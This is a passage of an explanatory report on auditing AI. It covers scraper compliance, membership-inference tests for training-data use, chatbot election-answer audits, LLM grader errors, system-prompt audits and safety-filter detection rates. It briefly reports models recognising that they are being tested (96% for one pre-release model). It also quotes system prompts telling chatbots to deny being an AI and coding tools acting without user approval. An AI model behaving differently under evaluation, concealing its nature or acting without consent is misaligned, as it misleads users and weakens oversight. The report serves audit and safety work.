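| Browsers run by software | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Compliance varied widely by company. Under the complete ban, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested nothing except robots.txt. Apple's crawler complied in only 4% of its requests, although Apple promises to respect the file. In an earlier test, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that seven crawlers, most of them from large AI companies, obeyed robots.txt, but that 20 of 23 third-party crawlers never fetched it.

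The percentages are shares of requests, not companies, so they exaggerate how many crawlers disobey. A crawler that reads the ban and leaves makes one request, while one that ignores it may make thousands. Some violations may also come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. But the study can't attribute visits from scrapers that hide their identity, and these may violate bans the most. It also covers only one website, in early 2025.

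In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a way to identify hidden scrapers. They built 20 websites about fictional people and companies, and showed each visitor different details, such as a person's home town. Two months later, they asked chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated at least two details that only one visitor had seen, that visitor had probably supplied the information.

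Many chatbots repeated details that researchers had shown only to search engines' crawlers, and many used scrapers that posed as ordinary browsers. An AI company's chatbot may therefore still get a site's content through a search engine, even if the site's owner blocks every crawler the company discloses.

The researchers then took half of the sites offline and banned all crawlers from the other half. One and two weeks later, these changes had done little to stop chatbots from repeating content that was already indexed. The test was too short to show whether the copies eventually disappear, and it covered information that chatbots look up, not training data. Still, it is direct evidence that a withdrawal can leave existing copies in use even when the original is gone.

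### Where the standards stand

Site owners who want their pages to appear in search results but not in training data often can't specify this in robots.txt. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a file that would also state prices and licence conditions, reports that over a third of identified crawler requests come from crawlers with more than one purpose. Blocking one of these crawlers can remove a site from search. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) adds that robots.txt covers only direct scraping, so it doesn't stop a developer from getting the same material elsewhere.

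Newer signals describe uses instead of naming crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft called AI Preferences, and the company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in 2025. The TDM Reservation Protocol can also point to licence conditions, but Lawenda found opt-outs in the protocol's dedicated file on at most 173 domains in each of the five countries.

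The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission.

| Document | What it states | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may visit | With server logs, whether named crawlers obeyed |
| Content Signals | Whether AI training and other AI uses are allowed | What the site asked for, but not how anyone used the data |
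| IETF AI Preferences (draft) | Preferences on training, AI output and search, for a site, page or file | The same, in more detail |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | A reservation of rights, with optional licence conditions | Whether a site reserved its rights and on what terms |
| EU training data summary | The main sources of a model's training data | Whether the developer names a large source, but not whether it used a particular photograph |

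No agreed standard yet exists for a valid opt-out. The European Commission began a consultation on acceptable formats in December 2025 but had not published a list by October 2026. German law requires a machine-readable opt-out for online works, while the text of the Slovak law does not specify a form. A Dutch court ruled that a robots.txt file blocking only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient opt-out. An auditor therefore has to state which country's rule the audit applies.

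### Consent to the use of a likeness

Copyright gives the person in a photograph little protection, because the photographer usually owns the copyright. US publicity rights cover commercial use of a person's likeness, and some other countries protect a person's name and image. Hutiri and colleagues point out that these rights are limited when applied to generative AI, and that only Denmark has changed its copyright law to protect people from deepfakes of themselves.

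Some of the worst harm involves sexual images. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence about AI used to make sexualised deepfakes of women and girls (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). A check of training data could miss this completely. Even if the developer has a licence for every training image, someone can upload a lawfully published holiday photo to an image generator and ask for a sexualised version. No consent record would reveal the problem, because nobody asked the woman in the photo.

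Outsiders can find such images by examining a system's outputs, as they did in early 2026 with sexualised images of real people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. An auditor can estimate how many such images there are from a random sample of public outputs, as Hong and colleagues did with résumés. Coders classify each sampled image by written rules. If they flag 400 of 10,000 images sampled from one million, the estimate is 40,000, with a 95% interval of about 36,000 to 44,000.

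Coding mistakes can matter more than sampling error. If coders wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images, they would add almost 10,000 to the estimate. They also can't see whether an adult agreed to an image, and they can't always tell whether a person is real. A public sample misses images that people make and share privately, so the true total could be much higher.

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose asking for permission when someone requests an image or a song. The system would refuse to use a person's work or likeness unless that person had allowed this kind of use. It could also record each request and the permission it relied on, so that auditors could compare these records with the outputs. The system would work only if it recognised the person, which is difficult when a user uploads a stranger's photo without a name.

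## Testing whether a model was trained on data without permission

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a language model on her books usually can't inspect the training data. She can only query the model and look for signs that the books were there. To convince a court, she also has to show how often the same test would wrongly accuse a developer who had not used them. (Even a convincing result doesn't settle whether she had given permission, which is a question for a consent audit.)

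Membership inference is the obvious tool for this test. Privacy auditors use it to guess from a model's probabilities whether a record was in its training data. In a privacy audit, the developer can hold some records out of training for comparison, but a rights holder working from outside has no such records.

### Why the false alarm rate is hard to know

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, use a thought experiment to explain why a test's false alarm rate is hard to measure. Suppose a developer collects a novel, then flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false alarm rate is the share of models trained without the novel that the test would still flag. Measuring it would require training many such models, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this for a commercial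 model.

Chance can solve the problem if it enters before publication. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. A model that never trained on the article should treat that number like any other. If the auditor ranks *N* equally likely numbers by the probability the model gives them, and flags the model only when the real one is among the top *k*, then

false alarm rate ≤ *k* / *N*

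The auditor doesn't have to retrain anything or know what else the model trained on. But most books and articles contain no such number.

### Comparing old text with new text

Many researchers estimated how often their tests gave false alarms by using text too new for a model to have trained on. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with those from after 2023. Zhang and colleagues point out that newer articles mention newer events and often cover different topics, so a test can tell the two groups apart even if the model trained on neither.

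*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a test's score can depend on which texts are compared. Its test, which needs only a model's text output, prompts the model with the first half of a text, generates dozens of continuations and measures their overlap with the real second half. On a later version of WikiMIA, the test had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers compared old and new versions of the same articles instead, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.55.

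Dates may not explain the whole drop. A new version of an article can keep phrases from the old one, which makes the two hard to tell apart even if the model did train on the old version. But an earlier study by Duan and colleagues, which *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises, avoided both problems by testing the open Pythia models on texts they had and had not trained on, all from the same collection. Common membership tests barely beat guessing.

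### The trace that one document leaves

Such results could mean that training on a document leaves no trace, or that it leaves a trace the tests miss. To investigate this, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired documents that were similar in source, length and predictability, then replaced some of the original training text with one document chosen at random from each of the 7,814 pairs. The institute had already released a model trained on the same data without these documents, so the researchers could compare the two models.

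In 85% of the 4,832 pairs in the main analysis, training improved the model's predictions more for the inserted document than for its partner. A single exposure therefore has a measurable effect, but how much of it an auditor can detect depends on whether they have a similar model for comparison. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was used for training, at a 5% false alarm rate.

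| Model used for comparison | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 | – |
| Published version from before this training stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Model trained on the original data in the same order | 0.77 | 13 |

Even with the best comparison model, the main test detected only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false alarm rate. At those rates, if 0.2% of the documents an auditor checked had been in the training data, more than 99% of the test's flags would be false. The test detected repeated documents much more often, finding 41% of scientific papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

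Without a comparison model, the tests mainly measured how predictable a text was. The benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches training texts and unused texts on quality, date and vocabulary. According to Banaei and colleagues, a common test called Min-K% averaged 0.66 on it. In their own experiment, which also matched documents on predictability, Min-K% scored 0.53. The two studies used different models and texts, but predictability probably explains part of the difference in scores.

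### Dataset inference

A publisher may not need to prove the use of any particular article. Dataset inference asks whether a developer used a whole collection, so it can combine many weak signals. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Take the suspect collection and a comparable collection that the model did not train on.
2. Compute several membership scores for texts from both.
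3. Use some of the texts to learn how best to combine the scores.
4. On the remaining texts, test whether the suspect collection scores higher on average.

The number of texts needed can be surprisingly small. Let *d* be the average difference within a matched pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The auditor needs about

*n* = (1.64 + 0.84)² / *d²* pairs

This is the sample-size formula for matched tests, with 1.64 instead of 1.96 because dataset inference tests for a difference in only one direction. Banaei and colleagues measured a *d* of 0.71 with their best comparison model. The formula then gives about 12 pairs, close to the 13 they report.

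The hard part is finding comparable unused texts. If the two collections differ in any other way, that difference may produce a false positive, and adding more texts only makes the false result look more certain. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on some scientific papers also improved the model's predictions for papers it had never seen. That improvement was almost twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. A publisher of scientific papers who used unrelated texts for comparison could easily wrongly accuse a developer who had trained only on other publishers' papers.

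Maini and colleagues, who adapted dataset inference to language models, suggested using unpublished drafts as the comparison. Zhang and colleagues object that a published version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model might give it a higher probability even if it hadn't trained on it. Publication also affects what other people write online. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because people have written so much about the published books.

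Other researchers have generated artificial texts for comparison. These are expensive to produce, and some difference from the real texts remains.

### Random strings that the data already contain

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, describe a comparison that doesn't require documents known to be unused in training. Web pages and code often contain random-looking strings, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes (codes that a program computes from a file). Anyone who knows the rule for generating a string can produce new ones that were equally likely to appear. If the model was not trained on the documents containing the real strings, it should on average give those strings no higher a probability than the new ones.

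Suppose an auditor finds 100 real strings and ranks each among 100 candidates, made up of the real string and 99 new ones. By chance, about 10 of the real strings should reach the top ten of their lists, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

If 25 of them did, the result would be five standard deviations above chance. Luck alone would produce a result this high less than once in 70,000 audits.

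Rossi and colleagues' own test uses the full ranking instead of counting the top ten. They generated 127 new strings for each real one and trained a classifier to combine several membership scores. They tested whether the real strings' ranks were spread evenly, as they should be if the model had not trained on those strings. They counted a p-value below 0.01 as evidence that it had.

They tried this on three sizes of Pythia and on OLMo 7B, whose training data are public, with 100 real strings per test. For each Pythia model, they tested eight sets of strings from the training data and two from unused data. For OLMo, they tested seven used sets and one unused set. The test was correct in all 38 cases. The highest p-value for a used set was 0.0031, and the lowest for an unused set was 0.066.

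Seven tests on unused data can't establish a low false alarm rate by themselves, because a method with a true false alarm rate of 35% could still pass all seven by luck. The better reason to trust the method is that the new strings come from the same random process as the real ones. That argument fails if the auditor generates the new strings incorrectly. In the researchers' checks, using the wrong letter case was enough to produce false alarms.

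The test's success on strings from the forum StackExchange is also hard to explain. No single membership score for the largest Pythia model exceeded an AUROC of 0.51, yet the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. This result seems to depend entirely on how the classifier combined the scores.

The method suits code repositories and technical forums much better than novels, which rarely contain hashes. It also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't disclose. A string may appear on several websites, so a positive result doesn't prove which copy the developer used.

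### Marks planted before publication

Authors who plan ahead can add their own random mark. The simplest is a random string hidden in a web page's code, where crawlers will copy it but readers won't see it. However, a developer can filter out strings that look out of place.

A watermark is harder to remove. The author rewrites the text with a language model that slightly favours a secret, randomly chosen half of the vocabulary, and later checks whether the suspect model favours the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected the watermark reliably when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked, but one author contributes far less than that to a dataset collected from the whole web.

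*RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking code by renaming variables, which doesn't change what the program does. A separate language model generates many similar names for a variable, such as "thread" instead of "task". The code's author publishes one at random and keeps the list. An auditor later ranks the published name among the others by the probability the suspect model gives each one, then adds up the ranks for all the marked variables.

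If the developer did not use the code, the total for *n* marks with *m* possible names each should average *n*(*m* + 1)/2. For 20 marks with 100 names each, the average is 1,010 and the standard deviation is about 129. Flagging only totals below about 800 gives a false alarm rate of roughly 5%.

In tests on small code models, this method detected over 90% of the marked repositories used in training, with a guaranteed false alarm rate of at most 5%. The best earlier method detected about 54%. But the method can't detect training on work that developers copied before the author marked it, which includes most of the work now in dispute.

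### Verbatim output

If a model reproduces a long passage from a work, the rights holder can show without statistics that the model was trained on it. Zhang and colleagues report that people who sue AI companies typically rely on this kind of evidence. It is strongest when the passage is long (at least 50 tokens or so) and hard to guess, and when the prompt reveals little of it. A summary is much weaker evidence. Some authors sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia and reviews.

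Even when a model reproduces a passage exactly, the match may not identify the source. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models completed passages they had not explicitly trained on. A model could also have learned the words from quotations or copies on other websites.

Hallinan and colleagues point out that these tests find only the training data that a model can closely repeat. This is the bigger weakness, because a model can't closely repeat most of its training data. It usually can't repeat a document that appeared only once in the training data, so failing to extract a text is poor evidence that the developer didn't use it.

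### Near-duplicates, paraphrases and altered data

News agencies sell the same story to many papers, each of which may edit it slightly. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) warned that an accused company could discredit an auditor by showing that the auditor's test also flags such near-copies. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem is.

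Researchers fine-tuned many copies of Pythia 2.8B on news articles, randomly varying which articles each copy was trained on. They then ran a membership test, which judges whether a given article was in the training data. They set its false alarm rate at 1% using articles with no near-duplicates in the training data. When they left an article out but kept near-duplicates of it in, the test wrongly flagged it 99.7% of the time. Other membership tests also failed badly, and the tests still failed badly on models trained after a standard clean-up had removed the closest duplicates.

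If a share *π* of the unused articles have near-duplicates in the training data, the overall false alarm rate is

(1 − *π*) × 1% + *π* × 99.7%

At *π* = 10%, that is about 11%, even though the auditor believes it is 1%.

A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses most of the articles that were used. When Liu and colleagues held false alarms to 5% even for unused articles with near-duplicates, the detection rate for used articles fell from 99% to 17% for those with near-duplicates and from 34% to zero for those without. The exact figures may not apply to a model's original training, which usually leaves weaker traces than fine-tuning. But syndicated and copied text is so common on the web that an auditor can rarely rule out near-duplicates.

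A developer could also make training harder to detect by paraphrasing a work first. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned a model on original or paraphrased texts and tested it with the originals. With a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power, the strongest test's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.92 after training on the originals and 0.67 to 0.75 after training on the paraphrases. They conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own for copyright audits.

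Their results weaken a negative finding more than a positive one, because paraphrasing mostly helps a developer hide that they used the data. It didn't hide everything, since the tests still reached 0.7 to 0.8 after full fine-tuning on paraphrases. Ertan and colleagues reply that it is hard to decide from the remaining signal whether a model was trained on the data, because paraphrasing shifts the scores and nobody knows where to put the cut-off.

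False positives can also be caused deliberately. Mangaokar and colleagues reversed the results of membership tests, including dataset inference, by altering fine-tuning data. An author could therefore, in principle, plant text online that makes an honest developer look guilty.

### Which claims survive

The easiest claim to support is that a model trained on similar content. Liu and colleagues left out the original article and could tell whether near-duplicates had been in the training data with an AUROC of 0.98. They recommend that auditors make only this broader claim, and not name the exact article, unless they can rule out near-duplicates. This evidence might be enough for a news agency that licenses every copy of its stories, but it is little use to a newspaper whose rivals legally published almost the same report.

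Under the right conditions, auditors can also prove that a model was trained on a particular collection. The most convincing tests use planted marks or random strings already in the text, because their randomness lets auditors calculate the false alarm rate. Dataset inference can also work, but only if the unused texts are comparable to those in the collection. Zhang and colleagues' objection remains strong for ordinary text and closed models. Banaei and colleagues show that a retrained model can supply most of what is missing, but few developers publish enough to make retraining possible.

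Auditors can rarely prove that a developer used one specific document. A test of the model alone would need a unique mark planted in the document or a long, distinctive passage in the output, and even then the developer might have used somebody else's copy.

Qu and colleagues defend statistical evidence by comparing it with DNA matching, and note that US civil cases require only that a claim is more likely true than not. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty. But if developers had used one in a hundred of the repositories tested, a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would be right about only around 15% of the repositories it flagged. A court would therefore also need other evidence, such as whether the developer was copying code from the same website at the time.

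### What courts have relied on

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, according to Ertan and colleagues. It considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour, so the ruling gives little guidance on whether courts would accept a membership test as proof. In other cases, including the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, rights holders have offered model output that reproduces their work verbatim, but this does not show that courts will accept such evidence.

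Documents are also better evidence than statistical tests when a court can get them. Liu and colleagues recommend inspecting the training data, signed records of its contents or access logs to establish whether a developer used an exact document. A statistical test may be most useful earlier in a dispute, when it could give a judge reason to order the company to hand over those records. Judges could also order a company to disclose its model's probabilities, which would let auditors run the stronger tests on closed models.

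## Audits of what chatbots say

A chatbot can give voters the wrong registration deadline even if its developer obtained all the training data lawfully. To find such answers, an auditor has to question the chatbot and judge its replies. This is harder than counting a hiring tool's decisions, because a chatbot can word an answer in many ways and people may disagree about which answers are harmful.

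### From voters' questions to an error rate

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six models on US voting rules:

1. They defined four main grades for an answer: accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or wrong.
2. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims, in English and Spanish.
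3. They put each question to each model once, in a new conversation with web search switched on. That gave 400 answers per model.
4. They compiled correct answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A language model marked possible mistakes, and seven analysts then graded the answers.
5. They calculated the share of answers with each grade.

Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 29% were flawed: 16% were incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% wrong (the parts don't add up because of rounding). The researchers conclude that 12% could mislead people and affect their ability to vote. That figure seems too low, because it excludes incomplete answers, which their own grading rules define as answers that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away.

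GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 questions per model, those four scores each have a margin of error of about eight points, so those models are too close to rank. The average for all six models fell from 71% to 55% in Spanish.

Other audits of election answers reported very different failure rates, partly because they defined failure differently. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in its main round of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries, but ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. When the testers also counted bias and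 poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed.

### Choosing the test conversations

A fixed set of questions is easy to repeat, so it suits comparisons between products or over time. However, a multiple-choice format can overstate a chatbot's accuracy. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's news. The best ones got over 90% right when they could choose from several options, but 11% to 13% less when they had to write the answer themselves, as they do for real users.

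In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people try to make a system fail. Experts are good at this because they know which rules are obscure. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models. None correctly stated that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls.

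Software can write far more attacks than experts can. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a system in which one model writes test cases, the audited model replies, and a classifier picks out the failures. The system found, for example, that a chatbot inappropriately gave users the real phone numbers of hospitals and suicide hotlines.

The share of attacks that succeed measures how easily someone can break a chatbot, not how often ordinary users come to harm. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke the company's election rules.

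Neither method captures much of the back-and-forth of real conversation, so some auditors have a language model play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, giving all their information at the start and rarely pushing back on the assistant's mistakes. This made the assistant look more successful than it was with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulation scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for other people.

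The study did not test for harmful answers, but an audit using simulated users who never get frustrated or confused would probably miss harms that arise when real users do. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that checking whether each simulated conversation sounds realistic isn't enough, because the differences may appear only across many conversations. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

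### How grading errors distort the rate

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so auditors often use a language model as the grader and have people check a sample. The model grader has its own detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *a*. If the true share of harmful answers is *h*, the grader will on average report

reported rate = *h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *a*

Suppose it detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

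| True harm rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 56% |

When harm is common, the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. When it is rare, false alarms swamp the real cases, and here the audit would report almost six times too much harm. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the formula for the true rate:

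*h* = (reported rate − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of *d* and *a*, which come from answers that people have also graded. Suppose people label 200 answers as harmless and the grader flags 5% of them. Its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, so a reported harm rate of 5.9% could correspond to an actual rate anywhere from zero to about 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human labels to correct the results for several models, because the grader may be more accurate on some models than on others.

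For rare harms, skipping the correction can take less labeling. To estimate a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 10,000 harmless answers just to measure this grader's false alarm rate precisely enough. If they graded a random sample themselves, about 1,500 answers would be enough. People could also check every answer the grader flags. In 10,000 answers, they would read about 585 to find 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

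In the voting audit, the check on the grader was too small to support one of the findings. A language model alone graded the 600 answers to leading questions, and analysts reviewed about 30 of them (5%). They judged its accuracy to be between 92% and 100%. The audit found that no model endorsed a false claim in more than 4% of English answers, or two out of 50. Because the grader may be wrong 8% of the time, the true figure could easily be several times higher or zero. The finding that models usually refuted false claims is much more reliable, because an error of that size would hardly change it.

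Human graders also make mistakes and disagree, so auditors need to check their grades. In the voting audit, analysts independently re-graded 300 answers. They also rechecked the cases where the English and Spanish grades differed most, to see whether the answers themselves differed in quality.

### Seven chatbots on voting questions

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on voting. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

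The 14% average doesn't show voters how much the chatbots differed. If every chatbot got the same number of questions, the four chatbots other than Claude averaged about 7%. A Claude user would then have been more than four times as likely to get a bad answer as a user of a typical chatbot among those four.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets software send questions straight to a model. Such interfaces make large audits affordable, but the answers may lack the safeguards and election features of the consumer product. De la Fuente and colleagues give the same warning about their results, since they tested five of their six models through developer interfaces.

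The objection is reasonable. Claude's consumer product, for instance, shows a banner that sends people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. States United recommends such banners because they don't depend on the chatbot getting the answer right. An auditor who collects only the model's text would miss the banner. However, a voter who trusts the text may ignore the banner, so an audit should record both the error rate and what else appears on the screen.

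*Innovating for the Public Good* reports comparable results on the web interface, which is the right kind of evidence to answer Anthropic. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of questions. With 100 web questions, an error rate of one in three would have a margin of about nine percentage points either way, so safeguards could still help somewhat, but it would be harder to argue that they fix most of the errors.

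The earlier voting audit had a similar pattern, with flaws in 36% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% from GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's objection, because that audit used the developer interface for both models and counted incomplete answers as flawed.

Testing the real product is difficult because it can change during an audit. Partway through States United's study, Google began replacing its written election summaries with lists of links. The summaries had mentioned a state's official election website 55.6% of the time, while the lists had no text that could recommend one. A list of links also can't contain factual errors in the way a summary can, so a product can get a better error rate by telling voters less. Tests through a developer interface would probably have missed this change. To support a claim about what voters see, an auditor should test the consumer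 product and use the developer interface only for additional questions, after checking that the two give similar answers. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers, but only a new test could confirm this.

### Harms that depend on the user

Two people using the same chatbot may get different answers, because many chatbots remember earlier conversations. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini paste identical questions into their own accounts. The researchers also put those questions to the models through the developer interface. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the developer interface but 35% in users' accounts.

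That is strong evidence that the two kinds of test can give different results, but it doesn't show that personalisation caused the whole difference, because a consumer product also has its own instructions. A wider choice of companies also doesn't harm anyone. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project that studies such differences in election answers, but the researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

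In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems* (August 2026), Cha argued that one-off simulated tests miss harms that develop as a system adapts to a person. Auditors usually decide what counts as harmful before anyone uses the system. They also tend to assume that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way and that their views don't change. Cha gives the example of a user who at first likes recommendations for food from their own culture but later sees them as stereotyping.

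The paper relies entirely on existing evidence: Wang and colleagues' experiment, psychological studies in which people from the same group disagreed about what was offensive, and reported incidents, including a suicide. This evidence makes it plausible that one-off tests miss serious harms, but it doesn't show how many they miss, or that longer simulated conversations would miss them too.

Simulating users may reveal some of the answers that audits without chat histories miss. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the chat histories of simulated users before asking it 514 test questions. For 23% of the questions, it gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history, though some of these answers would have appeared by chance in further runs. But a model can't easily judge how a particular person will experience an answer. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*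 (2026), four model graders predicted whether users would be satisfied with parts of personalised research reports. They did no better than always guessing the most common response.

Cha wants users to be able to report harm during a conversation, but warns that marginalised people could end up doing most of the work and losing the most privacy. Users can also report only the harms they notice. A voter who is given the wrong deadline has no reason to complain until it is too late, so auditors still need to test answers against known facts.

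### The instructions that users don't see

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products. A language model first proposed labels for individual instructions, either protective of users or problematic. Trained annotators then screened the proposals, and three experts made the final decision, calling an instruction problematic only if all three agreed.

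Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt included the line, "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Others had coding tools carry out plans without asking the user first. The experts put 29 instructions in a separate grey area, including one never to suggest ending a conversation. Because one dissenting expert was enough to clear an instruction, the audit probably has few false alarms but misses some problems.

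Almost every product also had protective instructions, and the average number rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that developers pay more attention to protecting users. But the prompts also grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so they had slightly fewer protective instructions per character. The share of products with a problematic instruction is a better measure, and it fell from 67% in early 2025 to 19% in the third quarter, then rose to 29%.

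The prompts came from public collections of leaked or published material. Lin and colleagues compared copies from different collections to check that they were genuine. The products are not a random sample of the market, however, and a prompt shows what a company told its chatbot to do rather than what the chatbot does. A model may ignore a bad instruction, or its training may lead it to refuse dangerous requests that the prompt doesn't mention. An auditor can use a suspicious instruction as a lead and test the product for the behaviour. Aims that a model acquired in training don't appear in the prompt, so finding them requires other kinds of audit.

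### Whether safeguards would have caught real failures

Many companies add a safeguard that scans conversations for harmful content. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, tested such safeguards on 68 conversations in which a chatbot had failed in public. In one, Microsoft's Tay said that the Holocaust "was made up". In another, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. The researchers wrote a corrected version of each conversation to measure false alarms. They tested ten moderation systems, along with three general language models that they instructed to act as moderators. Some of the results:

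| Safeguard | Failures detected | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| Lakera | 56% | 49% |
| LLMGuard | 76% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 7% |

(The false alarm rates here are shares of the 68 corrected conversations. The paper's own column gives the share of flags that were wrong.)

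Most of the dedicated safeguards would have missed many of these failures or flagged a large share of harmless conversations. One reason is that they mainly screen for offensive or dangerous language, but more than a third of the incidents the researchers reviewed involved false information. Most of them would not flag a polite answer that gives the wrong voting deadline.

The general models did much better, but the test favoured them. Their instructions listed ten types of failure that the researchers had derived from the same collection of incidents, and their training data may have included accounts of famous cases like Tay. The scoring was also too lenient on some dedicated safeguards. For those that couldn't process a whole conversation, the researchers counted a flag on the user's message as a detection in the failed version but ignored the user's messages in the corrected one. A safeguard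 could therefore get credit for flagging a provocative question without detecting anything wrong with the answer.

All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect more. But because failures are rare in everyday use, false alarms would still be a problem. If one conversation in 1,000 went wrong, a safeguard that performed as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did would raise about 50 false alarms for every failure it caught.

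## How access, data and computing power limit an audit

An auditor who sees only a chatbot's answers may not be able to tell a convincing lie from an honest reply. Auditors therefore ask to examine the system's inner workings. Companies often resist because they worry about exposing trade secrets or compromising people's privacy, and they can refuse unless a law requires access.

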